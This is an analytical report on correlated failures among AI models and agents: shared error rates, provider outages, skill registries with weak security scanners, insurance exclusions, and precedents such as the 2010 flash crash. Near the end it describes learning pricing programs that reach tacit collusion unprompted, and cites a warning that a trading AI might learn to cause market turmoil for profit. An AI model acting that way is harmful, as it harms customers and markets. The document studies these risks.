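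Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so the models may only be copying human habits. To find out, we would need to know how varied people's answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that AI had written most of what they received.

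In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers a thousand pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and he counted the majority label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

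Hard questions can't explain most of the correlation between the models' errors. Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffled each model's errors within the groups. The average correlation fell to 0.06. Human panels drawn from the same labels had an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the dataset, although this estimate treats the labellers as interchangeable.

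Several other studies from 2026 allow the same calculation. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* tested agents that forecast events and found that ten agents running on one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* had five models decide which software packages involve cryptography.

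| Source | Systems compared | Correlation | Effective number | Most it could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | 10 agents on one model | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 15 small models | 0.64 to 0.67 | 1.4 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | 5 models | 0.52 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
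| Kohli | 9 models from 7 developers | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

These correlations aren't fully comparable. The cryptography figure apparently comes from the models' answers rather than their errors, so it also counts agreement on right answers. The small models' correlation is between their average errors on each question, which leaves out the random variation between runs. That variation was almost completely independent, even between runs of the same model, so averaging many runs removes it and leaves the mistake that the models share.

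Only the forecasting study in the table used agents, and those agents all used the same model. The best evidence on different agents comes from *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026). It repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote the same missile-defence program. In the new experiment, five agent products, including Codex and Claude Code, wrote the program in three programming languages using 23 base models. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed an initial check, and Ron and colleagues ran these programs on a million test cases.

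At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 such cases would be expected if their failures were independent. But the programs were far from identical. When Ron and colleagues grouped them in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups had no failures. The people in the 1986 experiment also made correlated mistakes, so AI is not the only cause of shared errors.

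### Cases that are hard to count

For the purpose of counting errors, two firms that run the same model with different prompts mostly have the same system. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. They then let groups of programs vote, and measured how much of the improvement expected from independent programs appeared. Groups from different models achieved 43% to 44% of that improvement, and groups from one model achieved less than 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the language or the prompt.

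Prompts make more difference in creative work, at least on the surface. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or act as a startling poet, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

Models from different laboratories can be nearly as alike as models from the same laboratory. In Kohli's data, the error correlation was 0.44 between the two OpenAI models and 0.60 between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gives the latter pair an effective number of 1.25. On average, models from the same family were only slightly more alike than models from different families. A firm that buys a second model to check the first should therefore test whether their errors differ, because a different brand is weak evidence that they do.

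A system that runs a rival's harness on the leader's model is harder to classify. Hugging Face's copy of Deep Research ran on an OpenAI model and would have inherited that model's misconceptions. But a harness can prevent errors, for example by sending arithmetic to a calculator. GPT-6 Astra scored so much higher on ARC-AGI-3 in its specialised harness than in the neutral one that the two systems can't have shared most of their failures. The experiment by Ron and colleagues doesn't settle how much the harness matters in general, because they mostly ran each harness with its own developer's models.

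When many firms adapt the same open-weight model, the similarity of the resulting systems depends on how much each firm changes it. Kim and colleagues found that two versions of Meta's Llama, one of which Meta had extended to handle images, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both erred. Across models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a base architecture raised agreement by only 7.6 percentage points. But models can share an architecture, the design of the network, without sharing any trained weights, so starting from the same weights probably has a larger effect on average.

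### Why the errors converge

Many products run on few base models because a harness is much cheaper to build than a model. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists 31 OpenClaw-like agents written in languages from Python to Crystal, some of them small enough for an old phone. In the common design it describes, the agent sends difficult work to a language model in the cloud. The 31 harnesses may therefore depend on a handful of models.

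There are few independent estimates of market share for base models. The best-known come from Menlo Ventures, which doesn't sell models but is an investor in Anthropic. At the end of 2025, it put Anthropic at 40% of companies' spending on access to language models, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. Menlo has an interest in Anthropic's ranking, but less in the three companies' combined share of 88%. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares gives about 3.5, which means the market is as concentrated as one with that many equal suppliers. There must be fewer independent sources of error than that, since different suppliers' models also make similar errors.

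AI systems probably resemble one another partly because developers train them on much of the same public text. If hundreds of web pages repeat an old price for a bicycle light, several models may learn it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* names similar training text as a possible cause of shared error, along with the questions themselves and mistakes in the answer key. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answers, but removing those questions hardly changed the models' shared error. Models from the same family were also no more alike than models from different families, as we would expect if the cause were something all developers use.

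Distillation can pass on errors more directly, because the student model learns to reproduce the teacher's answers whether or not they are right. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to exclude this effect. Some of it may remain, because a developer can also distil a rival's model, perhaps by accident, since AI-written text is now common on the web. Some similarities have no public explanation. On Helm, a Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no stated connection between them.

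Shared benchmarks give developers the same targets. Developers who keep the changes that raise their scores on the same coding test will all fix the faults it detects. Faults that no popular test covers, such as trusting a competitor's press release, can remain in all their models. This mechanism is plausible, but none of these studies isolates its effect.

Agents also increasingly share the software around the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A company that sells market statistics can write one MCP connector and offer it to users of many agents, which is why both providers and users adopt the standard. In April 2025, Google and more than 50 partner organisations introduced Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents.

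A protocol only standardises the connection, so two agents can use MCP and still reason differently. Agent skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code for a particular task, affect how an agent does the task. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, counted more than 10,700 skills in OpenClaw's public registry by March 2026. If a popular price-comparison skill has agents record the lowest price on a page, agents built on different base models will make the same mistake when that price is the wrong one.

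Finally, customers want the same jobs done, and some jobs lead different systems to make the same mistakes. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures in their experiment to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Similarly, if a thousand managers ask for "competitors' prices" without saying whether to include delivery, unrelated agents may all leave it out.

Researchers can't yet say how much each cause contributes. Jiang and colleagues call the causes unclear because developers keep their training details private. In Kim and colleagues' three datasets, observable features, including company and accuracy, explained about a third to three-fifths of the variation between pairs of models. A proper test would require training otherwise identical models on different data, which would be very expensive for models as large as those firms now use.

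### Do real deployments differ more?

One objection to these experiments is that they give every model the same bare question, whereas firms give their agents different files, instructions and powers. Li and colleagues stress that OpenClaw-like agents differ in what they are allowed to access and how well they are isolated from the rest of the computer. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites earlier research showing that even equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. For example, two hiring agents might each be right about 90% of applicants but reject different people.

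The objection is strongest for private data. The bicycle-light firm's agent works from its own sales records, and a typing error in those records will not mislead any other firm. Changing the prompt, by contrast, adds no information about the market. When Kohli reworded the instructions for all nine models or reversed the order of the answers, the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Permissions mostly change what happens after an error. Two agents that believe the same false press release have made the same mistake, though the one that can change prices will do more harm than the one that can only write a report.

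Private data can also raise the effective number without making anything safer. Suppose the errors of a large group of agents have a correlation of 0.4, so that 40% of each agent's error variance comes from a shared cause and the effective number is about 2.5. If poor local records double each agent's error variance, the shared part falls to 20% and the effective number rises to about 5. But the shared error is as large as before, and each firm now has additional errors of its own.

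Mixing suppliers reduces the shared part, but only up to a point. A rough illustration combines the correlation of 0.68 for agents on one model with Kohli's 0.39 across models, although the two come from different tasks. On these figures, a thousand agents on one model are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Spreading them equally over four suppliers raises this to 2.2, and giving every agent a different model raises it to only 2.6. Most of the gain comes from the first few suppliers, and going further would require models whose errors are less alike.

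Nobody has yet measured the correlation across a large sample of working agents that have their own data and permissions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence for correlated failures in deployed multi-agent systems as limited. When an answer depends on a firm's own records, the correlation is probably lower than in the experiments. It is probably closer to the experimental figures when agents rely on general knowledge or the same public sources, as they do for much of a competitor report.

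## Failures that strike many users at once

A common failure is a single fault that affects many users at once because they share a component, such as a base model, a provider's servers or a popular add-on. Sharing a component can greatly change how many firms fail together, even if it doesn't make any single firm more likely to fail.

### The same average with a far worse worst case

Suppose 10,000 firms each face a 1% chance a year that their AI agent fails badly enough to stop work. On average, 100 firms fail each year, whether or not the failures coincide. If the failures are independent, their standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical year is from the average) is

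√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

so nearly every year brings between 70 and 130 failures. If all the firms use one system that either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the standard deviation is

10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 995

The average is still 100 failures a year, but in 99 years out of 100 no firm fails, and in the remaining year all 10,000 do.

With five equal suppliers, the standard deviation is about 445. At least one supplier fails in about one year out of 20, which is more often than a single system would fail, but such a year usually stops only 2,000 firms. Two or more suppliers fail in the same year about once in 1,000 years. These figures assume that the suppliers fail independently. If their models make similar errors, the effective number of suppliers could be well below five.

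Even a correlation of 0.01 between the firms' failures would raise the standard deviation from 10 to 100. That could mean that no firms fail in half of all years and about 200 fail in the other half. It could also mean that about 99 fail in every ordinary year and all 10,000 fail once in 10,000 years. A few decades of records would show the first pattern but probably not the second.

The harm can also grow faster than the number of failures. If only the bicycle-light firm's agent fails, shops can order from a competitor and a consultant can come the same day, but if every manufacturer's agent fails at once, the shops have no other supplier and the consultants have a waiting list. Suppose a failure costs $10,000, but each one beyond the first 500 in a year costs $20,000 because help is scarce. In an average year, independent failures would cost $1 million and failures of a single shared system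 would cost $1.95 million, although the average number of failures is the same.

### Two employers with one ranking

Sharing a system can also make the average result worse even when nothing has broken. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two employers who each hire one person from the same pool. Each employer can use its own staff's ranking of the candidates or a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every customer. The employers hire in random order, and each takes the highest person on its list still available.

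A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. Each employer's own ranking puts the outstanding candidate first two-thirds of the time, and the vendor's does so 80% of the time. When either ranking doesn't put her first, she is equally likely to come second or third. Each employer's chance of hiring her is then as follows.

| Rankings in use | First employer | Second employer |
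|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| First uses the vendor's, second its own | 54.2% | 40.8% |
| Both use the vendor's | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Each employer does better using the vendor's ranking, whatever the other does. But when both use it, each has a slightly lower chance of success than when neither does.

The loss occurs when the second employer hires. If the vendor's ranking has put an ordinary candidate first, it ranks the outstanding one second only half the time. An employer with its own ranking would pick her from the remaining two 75% of the time, because its ranking is independent of the vendor's.

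The trap exists only when the vendor's ranking puts her first between 73% and 83% of the time. Below 73%, an employer would prefer its own ranking when the other employer used the vendor's. Above 83%, both employers would gain from sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the private rankings are, some more accurate shared ranking creates this trap if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the employer hiring second must do better when the employer hiring first has used a less accurate ranking.

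The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that, for any number of employers and rankings, the best possible choice of rankings produces at most twice the total value that employers get when each chooses for itself. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the earlier paper.) The loss is small in the example above. The best choice is for the two employers to use different kinds of ranking, which gives a 95% chance that one of them hires the outstanding candidate, compared with 90% if both use the vendor's.

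Kleinberg and colleagues regard their limit as reassuring, but it still allows employers to lose up to half the value. The limit holds only if every ranking is more likely than not to order any two candidates correctly. If a ranking violates this condition badly enough, for example through a systematic bias, the loss has no limit.

In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) modelled a market with many employers and found a stronger case for independence. When employers judge applicants separately, an applicant needs only one high score to get an offer. As long as extreme errors are rare enough, the best applicants almost always get at least one such score, while the employers' standards rise to a level that weaker applicants almost never reach. Together, the employers then hire nearly the same people as they would with perfect information, even though each judges poorly. When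 employers share a ranking, its errors aren't corrected in this way, because every employer misjudges the same applicants.

### People whom every system rejects

When employers use systems that make the same mistakes, an applicant can be rejected by all of them. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues call this "outcome homogenization". They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, 0.1% of applicants will be wrongly rejected by all three. If the employers use the same software and reject the same people, that share rises to 10%, and the measure is 100.

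The risk is realistic because employers often buy their software from the same vendors. Bommasani and colleagues cite the vendor HireVue, which in 2021 claimed 700 customers, including more than 30 of America's 100 largest companies.

They tested two kinds of sharing. In the first, they trained models to make several related predictions about people, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. The models learned either from the same people's records or from different people's records in the same dataset. Models trained on the same records generally failed more of the same people, but an employer that checked only its own software's accuracy would not notice, because accuracy was nearly identical either way.

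Sharing a base model had mixed effects. Image classifiers built on a shared model failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch on one collection of celebrity photos, perhaps because the shared model had learned from far more varied images. In tests with text, outcomes were most alike when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small layer on top. These were small classifiers from 2022, so the results may not apply to agents.

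Bommasani and colleagues also found that the overlap was much stronger for individuals than for racial groups. A regulator that compares rejection rates by race could therefore miss people whom every employer rejects for reasons other than race.

Peng and Garg qualify the worry about repeated rejection. If employers have 500 jobs and 1,000 people apply, 500 will go without a job whichever rankings the employers use. Sharing a ranking changes who goes without and leaves out more of the strong applicants. But applicants who get offers tend to get them from every employer, so they can take the job they most want. On average, applicants in the model end up with employers they like better. Those who send many applications also have less of an advantage over those who can send only a few.

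This defence works when the number of places is fixed, as it is for many jobs and universities, but a bank that rejects someone need not lend the money to anyone else. If every bank wrongly judges the same small firms to be bad risks, fewer firms may get loans. Peng and Garg also leave aside the possibility that a shared ranking spreads one racial or social bias across the whole market.

### A faulty update in July 2024

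The best-known recent precedent for a failure shared by many users comes from ordinary software. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on computers. Falcon runs so deep within Windows that when it crashed, so did the whole computer.

Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals and banks depended on many of them. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, a cloud-outage insurer, estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of this.

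CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But computers that had already crashed often couldn't download the correction, so staff had to delete a file by hand on each one, and many firms took days to recover.

### When an AI provider goes down

Most AI agents stop working when their base model's provider has an outage, because the model runs on the provider's servers. On December 1, 2026, OpenAI acknowledged errors in ChatGPT conversations and in starting and resuming Codex tasks, according to IBTimes Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?* It was the second day in a row with problems. On November 25, OpenAI had also reported errors in ChatGPT, Codex's cloud version and ChatGPT Work, the mode for completing tasks such as editing files, according to UNN's *ChatGPT has experienced a major outage* (2026).

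Delegated work can fail even when the chatbot still gives advice. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT Down?* describes one user's complaint in November that ChatGPT Work could not create or read simple files, although ChatGPT still answered messages normally. The marketing manager could still have asked what to put in her competitor report, but she would have had to write it herself.

A person who leaves an agent running overnight may not learn of an outage until morning, while someone chatting with an AI system notices at once. During a Claude outage on August 24, 41% of user-reported problems involved Claude Code, compared with 31% for the chatbot, according to Outlook Business' *Claude Down! Users Report Outage Across Chat, Code And API*. One user warned that people with repeating or agent-run tasks would wake to find the work undone.

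On September 3, 2026, three rival providers failed on the same morning. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that single outages are common, but ChatGPT, Claude and Grok rarely go down together. Claude's errors began at about 13:23 UTC, Grok's at 13:30, and ChatGPT's and Codex's shortly before 15:00, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

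IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed* lists 15 affected parts of ChatGPT, including login, search and Deep Research, along with four parts of Codex. The coding tool Cursor also had problems, which it blamed on the failures of Claude and Grok, even though its ability to use models from several providers ought to protect it.

The timing of the outages suggests a shared cause, but the companies' explanations don't point to one. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and xAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, according to ChannelNews' *AI Outage*. Anthropic referred only to an "infrastructure issue". CircleID reports that the public status pages of Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare showed no major incident at the time, but says the providers may share a dependency that those pages don't cover.

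A coincidence is more likely than it may seem. An October article by IBTimes Australia, also called *Is ChatGPT Down?*, cites a monitoring service that had counted 45 OpenAI incidents in 90 days, with a median length of just under two hours. If the average was also two hours, something at OpenAI was faulty about 4% of the time. Three unrelated providers with that record would all have faults at once for a little over half an hour a year. But only one of the 45 incidents was major, so three serious outages should coincide much less often. The evidence best fits three separate failures, though a hidden link is possible.

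Even if the September outages were unrelated, each was a failure shared by that provider's customers. Providers can also depend on other companies. TRT Haber's *Küresel çapta kesinti*, from the Turkish state broadcaster, links another Claude outage to problems in Microsoft's systems that affected logins and connections to email and calendars. This is a single report, but it illustrates how a firm could buy from two AI providers and still depend on one company it has no contract with.

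### Popular skills and unreliable scanners

Agents also share the skills in OpenClaw's public registry, so a malicious command in one skill would reach every agent that uses that skill.

Xiong and Zhang (2026) copied the registry's entire catalogue of 65,175 skills in June 2026 for *After the Party*. The most popular 10% of skills had received 46.93% of the 62 million downloads. The most popular 1%, about 650 skills, had received 21.36%, an average of roughly 20,000 downloads each. A fault in one of these 650 skills could affect thousands of users, though probably far fewer than an outage at OpenAI would. Download counts overstate use, since people may download a skill several times or never run it.

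Few users left any sign that they had checked what they installed. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment. Yet 85% of those they could read contained text suggesting that the agent would use a sensitive power, such as running commands or connecting to the internet.

Users therefore depend heavily on the registry's three automatic security scanners. Of the 61,990 skills that all three assessed, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. They therefore disagreed on 23,702 skills, or 38%. Some disagreement may be acceptable, since scanners that look for different faults could catch more between them.

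Two security specialists reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, to measure how much the scanners caught. The best scanner flagged 61% of the skills that the specialists thought needed human attention, and the worst flagged 22%. The specialists would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These estimates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files Xiong and Zhang could verify exactly, so the rates for the whole registry may differ. A skill that needs human attention isn't necessarily malicious.

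The scanners' published rates imply that about 35% of the skills that needed attention got past all three. If their misses had been independent, the figure would have been about 23%. The sample is small and the estimate is rough, but it suggests that the three scanners together provide less protection than three independent ones would. Users who install only skills that pass all three would then be exposed to the same undetected problems.

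### Why insurers fear losses that arrive together

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers all 10,000 firms in the earlier example for $100,000 each. If failures are independent, it pays out about $10 million a year and hardly ever more than $13 million, so it can cover its claims by charging each firm a little over $1,000 a year.

If the firms all share one system, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. It must have access to the $1 billion every year. If investors want 8% a year to keep the extra $990 million available, the insurer's annual costs rise by about $79 million. Each firm would have to pay about $8,900 for protection against the same 1% risk.

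The real price would probably be lower, because a large insurer could use the same reserves to cover hurricanes and earthquakes, which rarely happen at the same time as a software fault. But the insurer would still have to know how many of its customers depend on each base model. Many customers might not know which model they depend on, since the agent could be part of a product they bought from someone else.

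In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. One exclusion WR Berkley proposed would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI, including products that contain it. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, also prepared optional exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

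An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Correlated losses are one reason for the exclusions. Insurers also complain that they can't see how AI models reach their answers, and they have few past claims to base prices on.

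If insurers withdraw, more firms may hesitate to delegate work to agents. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to make decisions for 300 simulated firms. By the end, 84% of the firms used AI when they could buy insurance, compared with 75% when they couldn't. Fewer firms also went bankrupt when insurance was available. But they generated the losses firm by firm, from separate runs of an agent on office tasks, so we can learn little from the result about whether insurers could survive a fault that hit all of one provider's customers at once.

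### Planning for a provider's failure

A firm without insurance can still prepare to work without its usual AI provider, but few firms seem to have done so across the whole company. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, surveyed more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries in 2026. According to the Russian trade publication Sostav, 90% said the ability to use different models and providers mattered in their buying decisions, but only 7% of companies had a company-wide plan to keep work going if they changed AI provider.

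The 7% figure may understate how well prepared companies are. Some departments probably have their own plans, and only 10% of the companies let agents make decisions in several business functions without a person's approval. A company whose staff still do most of the work can manage without AI for an afternoon. Tata Consultancy Services also sells technology consulting, so it benefits if companies think they are unprepared. But companies need a plan more as they hand more work to AI, and those that wait until agents run their accounts may find that nobody remembers how to do the work by hand.

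A second provider can greatly reduce downtime. If each of two providers is unavailable 1% of the time and their outages are independent, both are unavailable only 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. The firm has to test the second model in advance, because instructions and tools that work well with one model may fail with another. The firm could also run a smaller open-weight model on its own computers, which would keep working even if every large provider were down. Sostav reports that 46% of the surveyed companies already use open-source models for some tasks.

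Backup systems protect much less against shared mistakes than against outages. An outage produces an error message, so the firm knows when to switch to its backup. If the agent's usual model treats a false press release as true, the agent keeps working and nothing triggers the backup. The backup model might also make the same error.

### Repairing a shared system once

The main argument for sharing a system is that its provider can repair it for all users at once. The provider can also test it more thoroughly than any one customer could. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that improving a widely shared model or dataset benefits everyone who uses it. OpenAI, for example, says it fixed the routing error in its September outage within about an hour, and customers did not have to change anything.

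These advantages could outweigh the risk of a common failure. Suppose better testing cuts the shared system's yearly chance of failure from 1% to 0.2%. Over 500 years, we would expect 50,000 failures among 10,000 firms with independent systems, but 10,000 if they shared one, all in a single year. Sharing is then better unless a failure in that year costs, on average, more than five times as much as an isolated one. The shared system would cost $390,000 in an average year and the independent systems $1 million, using the costs assumed earlier, where help becomes scarce after 500 failures.

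Five times is a plausible limit for office work such as the competitor report, which can usually wait a day. It is much less reassuring for hospitals or payment systems, where a simultaneous failure could cause deaths or stop other businesses from trading. The calculation also depends on the improvement from 1% to 0.2%, which a provider would have to demonstrate. OpenClaw's registry shows that having many users doesn't guarantee careful testing.

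A provider can correct its model in an hour, but the fix does not recall emails that agents have already sent or reverse prices they have changed. A fault that causes no outage may go unnoticed for months. Comparing the agents' answers would not reveal it, because the answers would all match.

The system that delivers repairs can also spread a fault, as CrowdStrike's did. A provider can reduce this risk by sending each update to a few customers first. If a faulty update goes to 100 of the 10,000 firms and fails within a day, the other 9,900 never receive it. CrowdStrike had not staged its July 2024 update this way, and afterwards promised to stage similar ones. Staging helps much less when a fault takes months to appear, because by then everyone has the update.

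## What happens when many systems act on one another

Systems can do harm by responding to one another, even when each works as its owner intended. This differs from a common failure, which begins when something breaks in a component that many firms share. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that a seller on Amazon was asking more than $23 million for a textbook about flies. Two booksellers had let software set their prices. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's. Each round of adjustments therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and neither seller was watching.

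Nobody bought the book at that price, so the mistake cost little. Such a mistake is more serious when programs trade with real money and act faster than a person can step in.

### Sales that trigger more sales

On May 6, 2010, the main American share indexes, already down more than 4%, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, examines this "flash crash". MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary.

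At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program finished in 20 minutes, whereas in an earlier sale of this size, which took price and time into account, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

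The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell many times a second and avoid holding much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Soon they were mostly trading with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program used trading volume as its measure of how much the market could absorb, so all this trading made it sell faster.

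A simple model shows how this can get out of hand. Let V be the number of contracts that everyone else would trade in a minute anyway, and suppose each contract the program sells changes hands k times, counting the first sale. If the program sells S contracts in minute t, its sales in the next minute are

Sₜ₊₁ = 0.09(V + kSₜ)

If k is 5, sales settle at about 1.8 times 0.09V, the level they would have without this feedback. If k is 10, they settle at ten times 0.09V, and if k is above about 11, they keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell. The program's instructions are the same in all three cases, and only the other traders' behaviour differs.

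At 2:45:28 the exchange's safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price soon began to rise, even though the program kept selling for about six more minutes.

Individual shares then had their own crisis. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had systems that paused automatically after large price moves, a sensible precaution for each firm. But when these buyers left, other people's sell orders stayed in the market. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. The exchange's earlier pause had helped because it stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas the firms' separate pauses removed mainly buyers.

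The high-frequency traders do not seem to have malfunctioned. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the records of more than 15,000 accounts and identified the 16 most active intermediaries. The relationship between these traders' buying and the price was the same during the crash as on the three days before. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had contributed to the crash but had not caused it. The mutual fund's role is less settled. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never submitted orders for immediate sale, but a later study found that half of its orders were for immediate sale.

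Sales can also trigger more sales over several days. In the week of August 6, 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares with computer models suffered record losses. These funds bought shares that their models rated highly and bet against those rated poorly, so that a rise or fall in the whole market would roughly cancel out. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) proposed that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded money, and that its sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds also owned.

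Borrowing makes this worse. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money and $800 million in shares, and its lender lets it hold at most eight dollars of shares for each dollar of its own. If prices fall by 5%, the fund loses $40 million. It now has $60 million of its own and may hold only $480 million in shares, so it has to sell $280 million of its remaining $760 million in shares. That sale lowers prices for the next fund, which may have to sell as well.

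Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' holdings, so they simulated a typical strategy, which lost 6.85% over three days and gained 5.92% on the fourth. A fund that had borrowed to take positions four times as large would have lost about 27%, and would have missed the recovery if it sold then. In a follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction records to date a first burst of selling to 45 minutes on August 1 and a longer one to the morning of August 6. They also found that firms that normally smooth out trading began to withdraw on August 8, as others would in 2010. The evidence for a forced sale is still indirect, because no fund has been identified as the first seller.

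The funds had been similar for years without visible harm, but their similarity could become dangerous even if their models were right. Central banks worry that AI could make many more traders alike in this way. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models might take similar positions and behave alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. It also said a trading system might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it.

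These were warnings about what might happen. A survey that the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024 found that only 2% of financial firms' uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. In 2025, the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information and followed other traders less than people had, though instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd. But agents that reason alike may still sell at the same moment in response to the same news, even if they don't copy one another.

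### Prices that rise without an agreement

Interaction between systems can harm customers even when it makes every system's owner richer. In tacit collusion, firms keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to. Each firm expects that if it cut its price, the others would too, so it would gain few customers and all the firms would earn less. Tacit collusion is hard to prosecute because competition law deals mainly with agreements.

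In 2020, the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested whether simple learning programs would reach such an outcome by themselves. Two programs repeatedly set prices for competing products, choosing from 15 levels. Using a method called Q-learning, each program kept a table of how profitable each price had been, given the two prices set in the previous round. It mostly chose the best price in the table but sometimes tried another at random, less often as time went on. The programs could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention collusion.

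The economists measured the result by

Δ = (π − π_C) / (π_M − π_C)

where π is the average profit per firm, π_C is the profit under ordinary competition and π_M is the profit if the firms set prices as one monopolist. The programs typically reached a Δ of 70% to 90%. In the main version, each product cost 1 to make, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. A Δ of 85% there means that each firm earned about 44% more than under competition.

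High prices alone might only mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other program cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back over several rounds, which made the original cut unprofitable. Δ fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four, so adding competitors helped but did not restore competition.

Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds, though. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but its real rivals might behave differently from the simulated ones.

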